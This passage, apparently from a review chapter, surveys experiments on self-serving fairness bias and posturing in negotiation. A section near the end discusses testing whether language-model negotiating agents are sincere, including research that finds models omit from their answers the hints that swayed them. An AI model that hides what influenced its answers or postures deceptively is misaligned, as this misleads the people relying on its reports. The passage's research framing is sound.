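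These results can all be true at once, although they sound contradictory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an original experiment found that early knowledge of the role raised the impasse rate by 20 percentage points, and a replication found an increase of 5 points with a standard error of 8. Both results are in the same direction, but a result of 5 is nearly five times as likely if the true effect is zero as if it is 20, so an analysis comparing those two possibilities will favour zero. If the analysis instead compared zero with a true effect of 5, the data would barely favour either. A verdict of "no effect" can therefore mean that the effect is absent or that it is much smaller than the original estimate.

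Hippel and Hoeppner prefer the second reading. They attribute the Bayesian result to the smaller effect they observed under tight laboratory control. They may be right, but if tighter control shrinks the effect, then something in the looser setting was producing part of it, possibly something other than a biased reading of the evidence. The original experiment may also have overestimated the effect, as often happens when a striking result is the first of its kind.

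Their other reason for confidence is an analysis of how the effect came about. They tested whether learning the role early made people weigh the legal arguments in their own favour, and whether this bias made them less likely to settle. In their data, the bias completely accounted for the link between learning the role early and failing to settle. This fits the theory well, but the same data leave the effect itself in doubt. Nobody randomly assigned the bias, either, so people who showed it may have differed in other ways that made them less willing to settle. The original experiment also collected its ratings of the arguments after the negotiation, so the ratings could partly reflect how the talks went, since someone who has just failed to settle has a reason to insist that their arguments were strong.

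The finding also seems to conflict with the teachers' salary experiment, in which players gave the two sides' facts equal weight. This may be because Thompson and Loewenstein had people rate only the facts they recalled, whereas the accident experiment gave everyone the same 16 arguments, eight for each side. Someone who dismissed an argument while reading might forget it, and so never rate it, in the salary experiment, but rate it as unimportant in the accident experiment. Thompson and Loewenstein themselves suggested that people might discount the other side's evidence when they first take it in.

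It is reasonable to call the replication successful if that means it found an effect in the same direction and a plausible mechanism for it. The replication gives weaker support to the original claim that knowing one's role is an important cause of impasse, because that claim depends on the size of the effect. The best guess now is that learning a role early makes settlement somewhat less likely, but by much less than the 1995 experiment suggested and possibly not at all.

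### Old losses in new negotiations

People who have a history with each other can agree about the facts of a dispute and still disagree about whether the past should count. Dezső and Loewenstein (2019), in *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, created such histories at a university in Budapest. Each participant earned 1,500 Hungarian forints, a little under €5, by labelling five simple pictures. A coin toss then decided who would get the money. In the shared-history condition, each pair had one toss, so one partner won and the other lost. In the independent-history condition, each partner had a separate toss, and the researchers looked at the pairs in which one had won and the other had lost.

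At this point, both groups of pairs had the same unequal incomes, but one partner had won at the other's expense only in the first group. Everyone then took a quiz that paid into a pool shared with their partner, and learned exactly how much each of them had added. Each pair had three rounds to agree on how to divide its pool, which averaged about 2,090 forints. If they failed, the pool shrank by a fifth and a computer divided the rest at random.

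Before bargaining, the participants stated what they thought was their fair share of the pool. They earned a 300-forint bonus if their answer was within 10% of the average answer from a group of neutral judges, so claiming more than they believed was fair could lose them the bonus.

| | Shared history (91 pairs) | Independent history (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Losers' view of their own fair share, as a percentage of what they added | 135% | 114% |
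| Winners' view of their own fair share, as a percentage of what they added | 101% | 98% |
| Gap between the partners' views of the loser's fair share, as a percentage of the pool | 16 points | 6 points |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 22% | 7% |

Winners in both conditions thought the pool should be divided according to the quiz results and that the coin toss was irrelevant. Losers thought they deserved some compensation, especially when their partner had won at their expense. Chance alone had decided who won and who lost, so the difference between their views is hard to attribute to anything but their roles.

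The neutral judges' view of a fair division was closer to one side's view than to the other's. When the partners shared a history, the judges would have given losers 154% of what they had added, which is more than the losers themselves asked for, so the winners' views were further from neutral. With separate coin tosses, the judges would have given losers only 106%, so the winners were close to neutral and the losers were asking for too much by that standard. A bargainer who assumes that both sides are equally biased and offers to meet in the middle could therefore be unfair to the side with the better case.

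The evidence that these beliefs caused the impasses is weaker than the evidence that the shared history did. Dezső and Loewenstein estimated that 28% of the effect of shared history on impasse was mediated by the gap in fairness beliefs. Some of the rest may have come from rivalry, with losers wanting to beat the person who had beaten them. The researchers consider this compatible with their own account and point out that rivalry alone would not predict the different views about fairness, but it could still have caused many of the failures. A failed negotiation also cost an average pair only about 420 forints (roughly €1.30) between them, which made it easier to reject an offer that seemed unfair.

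### Comparison districts in Pennsylvania

Professional negotiators have more at stake and more practice than students in a laboratory. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, studied contract talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where both sides commonly use pay in comparable districts as a reference point. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, the researchers wrote to union heads and school board presidents across the state and asked them for a fair list of comparable nearby towns.

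A list of comparable districts can favour one side without containing a false statement. If three neighbouring districts pay $38,000, $40,000 and $42,000, a union that counts the two best-paying districts as comparable gets an average of $41,000, while a board that picks the two lowest-paying gets $39,000. Both averages are correct, and each side can describe its own as the going rate.

The researchers predicted that the districts on the unions' lists would pay more than those on the boards' lists, and that strikes would be more common where the lists differed more in pay. They combined the survey answers with records of contract talks, and *Choosing the Wrong Pond* reports support for both predictions. The second finding is valuable because it connects a difference in judgment with real strikes.

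The study is weaker evidence about what caused the strikes. Autor points out that it was not an experiment and that some third factor may have affected both the lists and the strikes. One candidate is variation in local pay. Where neighbouring districts pay very different salaries, two lists can easily differ and a reasonable salary is harder to identify, so talks might fail more often even if neither side was biased. Years of hostility between a union and a board could also lead both to choose more extreme comparisons and make strikes more likely. Union leaders and board presidents had also chosen their own roles, like the executives in Konow's example.

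Experience does not seem to make professionals agree about their own conduct, either. Landeo and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of bankruptcy lawyers said they always complied with the fee guidelines, while judges thought only 18% of lawyers did. Bias could explain the difference, but so could lawyers' unwillingness to admit to breaking the rules. Autor raises the same doubt about the lists from Pennsylvania. A union leader who names only well-paying districts may sincerely consider them the right comparison, or may be preparing an argument for the next round of talks.

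## Telling sincere conviction from posturing

A fairness claim is sincere if the speaker believes it when making it, and posturing otherwise. Both can lead to the same opening demand. Ruth may ask for $70 because she believes it is fair, or she may judge impartially that $60 is fair but ask for $70 because she expects Omar to haggle. The difference matters to Omar because Ruth may be less willing to lower her demand when he refuses if she believes it is fair.

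Researchers who see only offers have the same difficulty. *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion* (Bicchieri and Chavez, 2013) discusses an experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser in which a proposer offered a responder some of 100 chips. In one version, each chip was worth 30 cents to the proposer and 10 cents to the responder. When both players knew this, proposers offered slightly more than half the chips, which was only about a quarter of the money, and responders rejected about half the offers. When only the proposers knew the values, they still offered about half the chips, but few responders objected. An offer of half the chips could therefore come from a sincere belief that an equal split of chips was fair or from the hope that it would look fair.

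Researchers can tell sincere conviction from posturing in four main ways. They can ask people in private, pay them for accurate forecasts, ask them when their answers cannot affect their own payoffs, or see whether they keep to their claims when doing so costs them money.

### Private answers and paid forecasts

When researchers ask Ruth in private, as they did in the motorcycle accident case, her answer can't influence Omar. But she also loses nothing by answering insincerely, so she may repeat the argument she is about to use, or try to look principled to the researchers.

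Payment gives her a reason to be accurate. Suppose a researcher asks Ruth how likely it is that a neutral arbitrator would award her at least $70. She states a probability p and receives a lottery ticket whose chance of winning is

1 − (R − p)²,

where R is 1 if the arbitrator does award her that much and 0 otherwise. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, used a rule of this kind. If Ruth really thinks the probability is 70% and says so, she can expect to win 79% of the time. If she exaggerates and says 90%, that falls to 75%.

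This test catches people who exaggerate a forecast, but it doesn't measure what they think is fair. Ruth might correctly predict that the arbitrator would award her $60 and still sincerely think the arbitrator was wrong. Payment also doesn't remove a bias that she doesn't know she has. If her role has convinced her that the arbitrator will side with her, she will predict that because she thinks it gives her the best chance of winning the prize.

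### Demands, allocations and arbitrators

Halko and Miettinen (2017), in *From ideals to deals*, compared what people demanded in a negotiation with what they chose when nobody could refuse. Just under 200 participants in Turku, Finland, played in groups of four. In each group, a "rich" stakeholder started with €6, a "poor" one started with nothing, and the two had another €12 to divide. The other two players were arbitrators, who had €6 each and no share in the €12. One obvious fair division was to split the €12 equally. Another was to give the poor stakeholder €9 and the rich one €3, so that each finished with €9.

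The stakeholders submitted their demands at the same time. If the two demands added up to more than €12, all four players lost everything, including their starting money. Each stakeholder and each arbitrator also chose a division to impose if the decision were theirs alone. A computerised die then determined which choice counted.

| First-round averages | Poor stakeholder | Rich stakeholder |
|---|---|---|
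| Share the arbitrators gave this person | €6.94 | €5.06 |
| Share this person demanded | €6.07 | €5.40 |
| Share this person took when deciding alone | €7.43 | €6.87 |

Both kinds of stakeholder demanded less than they would have taken if they could, presumably because a high demand might have destroyed everything. The poor stakeholders even demanded less than the arbitrators would have given them. When bargainers would lose a lot from a failed demand and there is no second round, their demands can understate what they think is fair, though people often expect them to exaggerate it.

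The shares that stakeholders took when deciding alone are free of this caution, but they aren't pure fairness judgments either, because the stakeholders kept the money. Konow's theory, which Halko and Miettinen (2016) set out in the working paper, explains how greed and sincere bias can combine. Let m be the amount that impartial people would call a person's fair share, b the amount the person believes is fair, and x the amount the person takes. In a simplified form, the person chooses x and b to maximise

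x − f(x − b)² − c(b − m)².

The first term is the money. The second is the discomfort of taking more than one believes is fair, and the third is the difficulty of believing something that impartial people would not. The best choice is

b = m + 1/(2c) and x = b + 1/(2f).

So the person thinks their fair share is larger than impartial people would think it is, and then takes more than that. The rich stakeholders took €1.81 more than the arbitrators gave them, but we can't tell from this figure alone how much of the excess they believed was fair.

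In the next round, the stakeholders became arbitrators for other people, so their choices could no longer earn them anything. If the formerly poor had come to believe that poor stakeholders deserved more, they should have given such stakeholders more than the formerly rich did. They gave less, an average of €6.75 compared with €7.11, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

This suggests that the stakeholders had mostly been selfish. It conflicts with Konow's own experiment, in which deciders who had favoured themselves went on to favour strangers in the same position. Halko and Miettinen point out that nobody in their experiment had earned the money, and that Konow had found less bias when the inequality was outside anyone's control. Another possible explanation is that stakeholders sincerely believe in a convenient rule while it benefits them and stop believing in it when it no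 longer does, so an impartial answer given later does not prove that an earlier claim was a pretence.

Halko and Miettinen also looked at people who switched the other way, from arbitrator to stakeholder. They expected that having just made an impartial judgment would make it harder for these people to favour themselves. The rich ones did demand less (€4.72, compared with €5.40 for rich stakeholders who had never arbitrated). But when they alone decided, they took €6.77, almost as much as rich stakeholders who had never arbitrated, and the poor ones took €8.26, more than their counterparts. In one statistical test, former arbitrators chose divisions further from the impartial average, while another showed no reliable change in the gap between rich and poor. At least, a turn as an arbitrator did not stop people from taking more than arbitrators thought fair.

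### Claims that cost the speaker

If Ruth turns down $50 and leaves with $20, she gives up $30 to stand by her claim, which is better evidence of conviction than anything she could say for free. But she might also refuse because she is angry with Omar or wants a reputation as a tough negotiator. And if she accepts the $50, she may still believe that $70 was fair but need the money.

A second version of this test checks whether Ruth applies her rule when it works against her. Suppose Omar does 70% of the work on their next project. If Ruth still favours proportional pay, her principle is probably sincere. If she now wants equal shares, she may have been posturing the first time, or her sincere judgment may have shifted with her role. Halko and Miettinen mention a study by Ubeda in which people made many such decisions and switched to whichever ideal paid them most. Such switching shows that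 self-interest influenced their choices, but not whether they knew it.

Bicchieri and Chavez asked participants about their beliefs and had them make choices that could cost them money. The 64 participants played three anonymous games, each with a new partner and $10 to divide. A proposer could offer $5 each, offer $8 for themselves and $2 for the responder, or let a coin decide between these two offers. If the responder refused, neither got anything. Responders refused 10 of the 31 reported $2 offers. They could not have been building a reputation, since they were anonymous and would not meet the same proposer again. Their objection was evidently real, although anger could have added to it.

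The experiment's main purpose was to distinguish two ways of getting around a social norm. Norm manipulation means picking whichever reading of a norm suits you best. For example, American diners are expected to tip 15% to 20%, so someone who always leaves 15% can say they follow the norm. Norm evasion means deliberately breaking the norm where nobody can see.

The coin allowed for both sincere conviction and posturing. In one game, responders could see whether the proposer had used the coin, so a proposer who used it could regard even a resulting $8–$2 split as the product of a fair procedure. In another, responders knew about the coin but could not tell whether an $8–$2 offer came from the coin or from the proposer. A proposer could therefore choose the uneven split and let responders think the coin might have produced it. Before each game, both sides privately said which options they considered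 fair and what they thought others would say.

Bicchieri and Chavez found that people who manipulated the norm believed their uneven offers were fair and wrongly expected responders to agree, while people who evaded the norm knew their offers were unfair. What people said about fairness beforehand distinguished those who made an $8–$2 offer in good faith from those who made the same offer knowing it was unfair.

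That conclusion depends on private answers, and a proposer who is about to make an uneven offer has a reason to call it fair even in private, if only to avoid admitting in writing that it is unfair. All participants also played the games in the same order, because other orders had confused people in pilot studies, so experience with the earlier games may have affected the later ones.

### Debaters who convinced themselves

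These tests assume that a person either believes a claim or doesn't. But according to a hypothesis that Schwardmann and colleagues credit to von Hippel and Trivers, people often convince themselves in order to convince others. Someone who believes their own case has nothing to hide, so no nervous habit or hesitation can give them away. Ruth might choose $70 on Monday as a tactical opening bid and believe by Thursday that it is fair.

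International debating competitions are a good place to test this because organisers assign sides at random and everyone knows it. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments. After learning their topic and side, the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, then answered questions before they spoke. One topic was whether to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. The debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey had seen more disadvantages than advantages for Britain in the Schengen Area. This claim would help one side's case if true.

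Before the tournament, the two sides' average estimates were the same. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters proposing the motion rated facts that helped their side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams proposing the motion in other rooms would win. An hour of hearing the opposing arguments did not reliably reduce either gap.

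The researchers rewarded accuracy with the lottery tickets described above, and at two of the tournaments they randomly set the prize at either €5 or €50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but the drop could have been due to chance. The tournament's judges answered the same questions but had no side to argue. Compared with them, debaters lost an average of about €2 in expected winnings because of their beliefs when the prize was €50. Someone who was only posturing would have had no reason to give up that money.

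It is less clear why the debaters changed their minds. On average they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and the researchers estimated that this imbalance explained 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence. Self-persuasion could therefore be a by-product of preparing a case. Debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side scored slightly higher, as von Hippel and Trivers would predict, but the evidence for this was marginal.

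The study concerned facts and the strength of arguments, so it is only indirect evidence about fairness. Its closest measure to a moral judgment was how participants chose to divide money between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side. The side they were assigned had no clear effect on that choice before the debate and a small effect afterwards. Across all three measures, the effects averaged about a fifth the size of those in earlier laboratory studies.

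Even so, the results make conviction and posturing harder to tell apart. A debater who argued for free movement had not chosen that side out of conviction, yet fifteen minutes later would bet money on facts that supported it. The tests can establish what someone believes when asked, but not that the belief came before the wish to win, so a sincere claim may have begun as a tactic.

### What sincerity can mean for a language model

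It is unclear whether language models believe anything, so a test of their sincerity has to rely on their outputs. A model's fairness judgment is sincere in a limited sense if it stays the same whether the model gives it in private or in public and however the question is worded, matches the reasoning the model writes before answering, and carries over into its later choices.

Suppose an agent acting for Ruth tells Omar's agent that $70 is fair. A researcher could ask Ruth's agent what is fair in a channel that Omar's agent can't read, rephrase the question several times, and later have Ruth's agent divide money between two strangers who did 70% and 30% of the work. If the agent keeps to 70%, its judgment is stable. If it tells Omar's agent $70 but says $50 in the private channel, the first figure looks like posturing.

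Tests that involve money work less well on AI agents than on people. An agent has no use for a prize, and when it holds out until a deal collapses, the person it represents bears the loss. A costly refusal is therefore weaker evidence that an agent is sincere.

Written reasoning looks like a more direct source of evidence. Many current models produce a chain of thought, text that works through a problem before the final answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it.

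The rate varied from 40% to 90% depending on the model. For hints about what the user thought, it averaged 54%. These hints are the closest to the situation of an agent representing someone, since the agent usually knows what its principal wants. If adding "you represent Ruth" moves an agent's answer from $60 to $70, its reasoning may mention only the value of rewarding hard work.

Young's keyword search also found acknowledgements of hints in the chain of thought in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. He concludes that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it in their answers. That would be like a person admitting something in private and hiding it in public. But final answers tend to be much shorter than the reasoning, so they may leave out the hint along with most other things.

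The percentages also depend on how the reasoning is checked. Young reports that three automatic methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. On hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed little more often than chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that written reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, and that measures of faithfulness are tied to particular tasks. A rate from science questions may not hold for fairness judgments.

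Reasoning text is more useful as evidence of posturing than as evidence of sincerity. If an agent writes that $60 would be fair but that it will claim $70 to leave room for concessions, the text shows that it is posturing. If it justifies the $70 only by citing hard work, it may still be responding to its instructions. People with a self-serving bias also leave the influence of their role out of their reasons, and they may be entirely sincere.

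### Is the model only playing a part?

One objection is that an agent told to represent Ruth is playing a part. It says what Ruth's representative would plausibly say, so it has no belief for its words to match or contradict.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,700 simulated games in which two agents had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide $10. Each agent was assigned a greedy, fair or selfless outlook, and the agents almost always chose strategies that matched it. Changing the prompt templates made no significant difference to the results. An outlook assigned in one sentence can therefore be stable across different wordings, so this stability is not enough to establish conviction.

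The agents told to be greedy or selfless reached less extreme outcomes than the researchers expected of people with those traits. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences had moderated them. If so, how a model bargains depends on its general training as well as its assigned role. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions more closely or less closely.

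The objection may be right about belief, but the tests are still useful because Ruth needs to know whether her agent's claims change with the audience. A lawyer plays a part too, and her client can still find out whether she gives the same assessment in her office as in court. If Ruth's agent calls $70 fair whoever is asking, the figure will also shape its advice to her, and she may turn down good offers because of it. If it calls $70 fair only when Omar's agent can read the message, Ruth can treat the claim as a bargaining move.

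The comparison works only if the agent can answer the private question outside its role. An agent instructed to defend Ruth's position to everyone will also defend it to the researcher, so its consistency will show only how broad the instructions were. The researcher could instead tell the agent that the negotiation is over and that Ruth now wants an impartial opinion. Asking a fresh copy that has never represented Ruth would not isolate posturing, because any difference between the two agents' answers might come from a bias that the role produced.

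The timing of the private question also matters. A model's earlier messages in a conversation are part of the input for its next answer, so an agent that has argued for $70 over twenty messages may answer $70 in private for that reason alone. Asking the question both before and after the argument, as in the surveys of debaters, would show whether this happens.

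## Equal against proportional division when contributions differ

If Ruth and Omar had each done half the work, equal and proportional division would give the same result. Because Ruth did 70%, two ways to divide the $100 stand out: $50 each, or $70 for Ruth and $30 for Omar. Hardly anyone would propose $63 and $37, although it would also leave both better off than no deal.

Bargainers can't settle on a division from the payoffs alone, so it matters which divisions stand out. Suppose Ruth and Omar each write down a demand, and each gets that amount if the two demands add up to $100 or less. Ruth should write $50 if she expects Omar to write $50, and $70 if she expects him to write $30. The same holds for every division that gives both of them more than $20, so each has to guess how much the other will demand. Crawford (2013), in the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, calls this a coordination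 problem and quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on why it is hard. Each side would usually rather give way than lose the deal, and the other side often knows it. A bargainer who wants to stand firm therefore needs a reason that the other will find credible.

A fairness rule can provide that reason. Ruth can easily explain why she won't go below $70, but she would struggle to explain why she will accept $63 and not $62. Economists use the term "focal point" for an outcome that both sides recognise as a natural place to stop. When there is only one, agreement comes easily. *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2003) points out that people in earlier experiments who had equal power and no prior claims almost always split the money in half.

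When contributions differ, proportional division becomes a second focal point alongside equal division, so each side has a respectable argument for a different split. Each side also has a reason to favour the rule that gives it more, and Messick and Sentis found that people leaned this way even when they answered privately.

### Equal tickets or equal winnings

Two rules can compete even when nobody has contributed anything, as in the lottery-ticket experiment from *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982), with its prizes of $20 and $5. Players who failed to agree got nothing. If the $20 player gets t of the 100 tickets, and so a t% chance of winning, the players' expected winnings in dollars are

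0.20 × t and 0.05 × (100 − t).

These are equal when t is 20.

| Tickets for the $20 player and the $5 player | $20 player's expected winnings | $5 player's expected winnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | $10.00 | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| 35 and 65 | $7.00 | $3.25 | $10.25 |
| 20 and 80 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $8.00 |

Each ticket moved from the $20 player to the $5 player lowers the first player's expected winnings by 20 cents and raises the second's by only 5 cents. Moving from equal tickets to equal winnings therefore costs the $20 player $6 and gains the $5 player $1.50. One could reasonably object to equal tickets because they give one player four times the other's expected winnings, or to equal winnings because they reduce the expected total by more than a third.

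Roth (1986) explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that because each player can only win their own prize or get nothing, their attitudes to risk can't affect what a given number of tickets is worth to them. Nash's theory then treats the two players as interchangeable and predicts 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know them. In an earlier experiment by Roth and Malouf, players who knew only their own prize settled very close to 50 tickets each. But when both knew both prizes and the prizes differed, the agreements clustered at either equal tickets or equal expected winnings. An average near the middle of these two clusters, such as the 33% that Konow reported for the $20 player, can therefore arise even when many deals follow one rule or the other.

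A further experiment tested whether players would accept any convenient rule for dividing the tickets. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes how Roth, Malouf and Murnighan stated the prizes in chips, which the players could exchange for money. In one version, each player knew how many chips the other could win but not what those chips were worth. The player with the smaller chip prize could have demanded more tickets to equalise the expected number of chips, just as the $5 player did with money. But the players settled near 50 tickets each.

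Chips did not work as well as money, which suggests that people don't simply adopt whichever rule favours them. A rule seems to help its user only if the other side also takes it seriously. Crawford summarises the results as a shared ranking, in which players used equal money if they knew enough to work it out, then equal tickets, and equal chips last.

### When the second rule leads to failure

Roth and Murnighan varied which player knew both prizes. In half the pairs, common instructions also told both players who would know what. In the rest, neither player knew whether the other knew both prizes. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the percentage of pairs that failed to agree.

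| Who knew both prizes | Players knew what the other knew | Players were unsure what the other knew |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. They clustered at 50 tickets each when that player didn't know, and a second cluster appeared at 20 and 80 when that player did. Disagreement was significantly more common only when the $5 player knew both prizes and the players were unsure what the other knew, so a second possible division did not always make failure more likely. When both players knew who had which information, the failure rate ranged from 14% to 20%, with no clear sign that the $5 player's knowledge raised it. Konow reports failure rates of 28% when only the $5 player knew both prizes and 11% when neither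 did, but these figures don't separate pairs who knew what the other knew from pairs who were unsure.

Roth offers an explanation for the 33%. Suppose the $5 player asks for 80 tickets and explains that their prize is only $5. The $20 player, who doesn't know the other prize, may honestly doubt this. But the $5 player doesn't know that the $20 player lacks this information, so they can't tell whether the doubt is honest or a ploy. A player who mistakes honest doubt for a ploy may hold out too long. Bargaining can therefore fail even when neither player has a biased view of what is fair and both know that many divisions would benefit them both.

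Roth and Schoumaker proposed that information about prizes affects bargaining by changing what players expect the other side to accept, and they tested this by changing those expectations directly. Both players knew that one prize was $40 and the other $10. For the first 15 of 25 games, participants thought they were bargaining with other people but faced a computer program. In one group, the program let the $10 player get about 80% of the tickets and held the $40 player to about 20%. In another, it let both types of player get about half. Participants then bargained with others from their own group and could see each opponent's recent results.

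The experiment showed that bargainers with different expectations obtained different payoffs and that more than one set of expectations could last. The two groups faced the same prizes and rules, so the game itself didn't make any division fairer in one group than in the other. A player who had got used to 80% might have come to think it fair, but only needed to expect that the other side would concede it.

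### Salaries a firm can no longer pay

Nobody had earned a larger prize in the lottery experiments. Gächter and Riedl's experiment is closer to Ruth's situation because one person in each pair had done better at a task. They recruited 90 students in Vienna, and each pair played the heads of two departments in a firm. The firm's policy was to pay the better performer 1,660 points and the other 830, and a quiz of 16 general knowledge questions determined who the better performer was. Participants learned who had scored higher but not the scores.

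Each pair then rolled two dice. If the total was 11 or 12, the firm paid the usual salaries. If it was lower, business had turned bad and the salary budget fell from 2,490 points to 2,050, worth about €15. The pair then had 15 minutes to agree, over a computer network, on how to divide the reduced budget. If they failed to agree, they earned nothing from the task.

The old salaries exceeded the new budget by 440 points, so the firm could not pay both in full. Several impartial rules could deal with the shortfall:

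- Equal division gives each person 1,025 points.
- Proportional division cuts both salaries by the same percentage and gives the quiz winner 1,367 points, or two-thirds of the budget.
- Taking 220 points from each salary gives the winner 1,440, or 70%.
- Paying the loser's 830 in full leaves the winner 1,220, or 60%.

The old salaries gave the winner no extra bargaining power. Either person could reject any offer, and if they failed to agree, both would get nothing. If the salaries affected the outcome, it was because people thought the salaries should matter, or expected the other person to think so.

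Before the talks, participants stated privately what a neutral arbitrator would consider a fair division. On average, winners put the winner's fair share at 64.0%, and losers put it at 61.6%. Konow contrasted this small gap with the much larger one in the lawsuit experiment. The gap amounts to about 50 points, or roughly 37 euro cents, and the evidence that it was more than chance is borderline. Few people on either side chose equal division, although of the rules above, it would have paid losers the most.

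Their messages during the talks show a similar pattern. In 33 of the 42 messages in which winners appealed to fairness or to what they were owed, they argued for an unequal division because they had performed better. But losers also accepted that argument in 13 of their 28 such messages, though they usually proposed a smaller share for the winner than winners did. Most of the other losers argued for equal shares.

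### From private judgments to offers and delays

Comparing the opening offers with private fairness judgments helps separate tactics from belief. Winners who made the first offer thought 66.7% was fair for the winner but asked for 71.6%. Losers who made the first offer thought 61.1% was fair for the winner but offered the winner 52.4%. The two groups' offers were about 19 percentage points apart, while their fairness judgments were less than 6 points apart. Most of the gap in offers was room for bargaining, so treating the offers as statements of principle would greatly overestimate the disagreement about fairness.

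The judgments still predicted how the talks went. Among pairs that reached a deal, talks lasted 737 seconds on average when the winner judged the winner's fair share to be higher than the loser did, and 435 seconds when the loser judged it to be higher. Pairs whose judgments differed more in favour of each person's own side made smaller and later concessions. Pairs that settled in the last minute had started 5.2 points apart in their judgments on average, compared with 0.3 points for pairs that settled earlier. Deals gave the winner 60.5% on average. The most common deal was the proportional split, and only 11% were equal splits.

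The link to failure to agree is much weaker. Seven of the 44 pairs that bargained for real money (16%) failed to agree. The two bargainers' fairness judgments differed by an average of 4.8 points in these pairs, compared with 2 points in the pairs that agreed, but with only seven failures this could easily be chance. Gächter and Riedl argue for an indirect connection, because pairs that failed had opened further apart and conceded less, and fairness judgments predicted both. But tactics also affected the opening offers and probably the concessions, so they may have contributed more to the failures than beliefs about fairness did.

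Another 22 pairs answered the arbitrator question before they took the quiz. Those who later won gave the winner 61.8%, and those who later lost gave 62.3%. Because roles were assigned by the quiz rather than a coin toss, the winners might have been people who already favoured rewarding performance, but these figures show no sign of that. The small gap in the main experiment therefore looks like an effect of the role.

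However, judgments made before the quiz did not predict offers, concessions, delays or deals. Gächter and Riedl suggest that people commit themselves to a fairness judgment once they know what they stand to gain from it. But people who already planned to hold out for two-thirds may have written down two-thirds when asked what was fair. The answers were private but had no effect on pay, so we can't tell from the experiment whether beliefs about fairness guided the bargaining.

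An early judgment also did not make agreement more common. Five of these 22 pairs (23%) failed to agree, compared with 16% in the main experiment, and the difference could be due to chance. In the motorcycle accident experiment, by contrast, people who judged the case before learning their side settled more often. The same precaution may have had little room to help in Vienna, where people in the two roles barely disagreed to begin with.

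### Knowing only who did better

The firm's old salaries gave participants in Vienna an exact ratio of two to one, which real partners seldom have. Karagözoğlu and Riedl (2015), in *Performance Information, Production Uncertainty, and Subjective Entitlements in Bargaining*, kept the quiz and the story about department heads but removed the old salaries. The pair's combined score determined whether they had 1,390, 2,050 or 2,710 points to divide. Only some participants learned which member of their pair had scored higher. Everyone then answered the arbitrator question and had ten minutes to agree on a division.

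When participants did not know who had done better, their fairness judgments were mostly compatible and most talks ended in an equal split. When they did know, the better performers thought they deserved more, and most pairs' judgments became incompatible. Talks also took longer, concessions were smaller, and the deals shifted in favour of the better performer.

Participants who never learned the ranking had already guessed both scores, and they were paid for accurate guesses. Many of them probably thought they had done better, since in Vienna even the losers rated their general knowledge above average. Yet equal division was still the usual outcome. A private belief about one's own contribution apparently had less influence than a ranking that both sides knew, much as chips had failed to displace an equal division of tickets.

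A ranking can show who deserves more without showing how much more. Proportional division would give the better performer 60% if the scores were 12 and 8, but 53% if they were 9 and 8. Two people who both favour proportional division can therefore name different shares if they guess different scores. Some of those guesses may be self-serving, but the difference between the shares does not measure bias alone.

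Karagözoğlu and Riedl also added luck. For some pairs, there was a 75% chance that the size of the budget did not depend on the quiz. This affected the fairness judgments only slightly, although it might weaken the better performer's claim if people deserve credit only for what they control. The participants may have reasoned that luck had changed the amount to divide but not who had done better.

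Information that introduces a second fairness rule can also help bargainers. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2022) studied negotiations over several issues at once and found that more information led to more agreements when the surplus was small. When the surplus was large, more information could backfire, partly because it brought out conflicting views of fairness and partly because it made people take more risks.

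### Bias or ordinary disagreement

| Experiment | Source of inequality | Role gap | Difficulty in agreeing | Typical settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan | Prizes of $20 and $5 | Not measured | 8% to 33% failed | Equal tickets, with a second cluster at 20 and 80 when the $5 player knew both prizes |
| Gächter and Riedl, judgment after the quiz | Quiz result and old salaries of 2:1 | About 2.5 points | 16% failed | 60.5% for the winner on average, most often two-thirds |
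| Gächter and Riedl, judgment before the quiz | The same | None | 23% failed | 62.3% for the winner on average |
| Karagözoğlu and Riedl, ranking known | Quiz result | Better performers claimed more, and most pairs' judgments were incompatible | Longer talks and smaller concessions | Unequal, in favour of the better performer |
| Karagözoğlu and Riedl, ranking unknown | Quiz result that neither knew | Most pairs' judgments were compatible | Shorter talks and larger concessions | Equal split |

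The best evidence of bias in these experiments is the gap of about 2.5 points in Vienna, together with its absence when people answered before the quiz. But the gap is small compared with the differences between people in the same role. The standard deviation was 6.2 points among winners and 6.8 among losers. With that much spread and no gap between roles, the difference between randomly paired winners and losers would still have a standard deviation of about 9 points. In many pairs, the winner would think winners deserved more than the loser thought they did.

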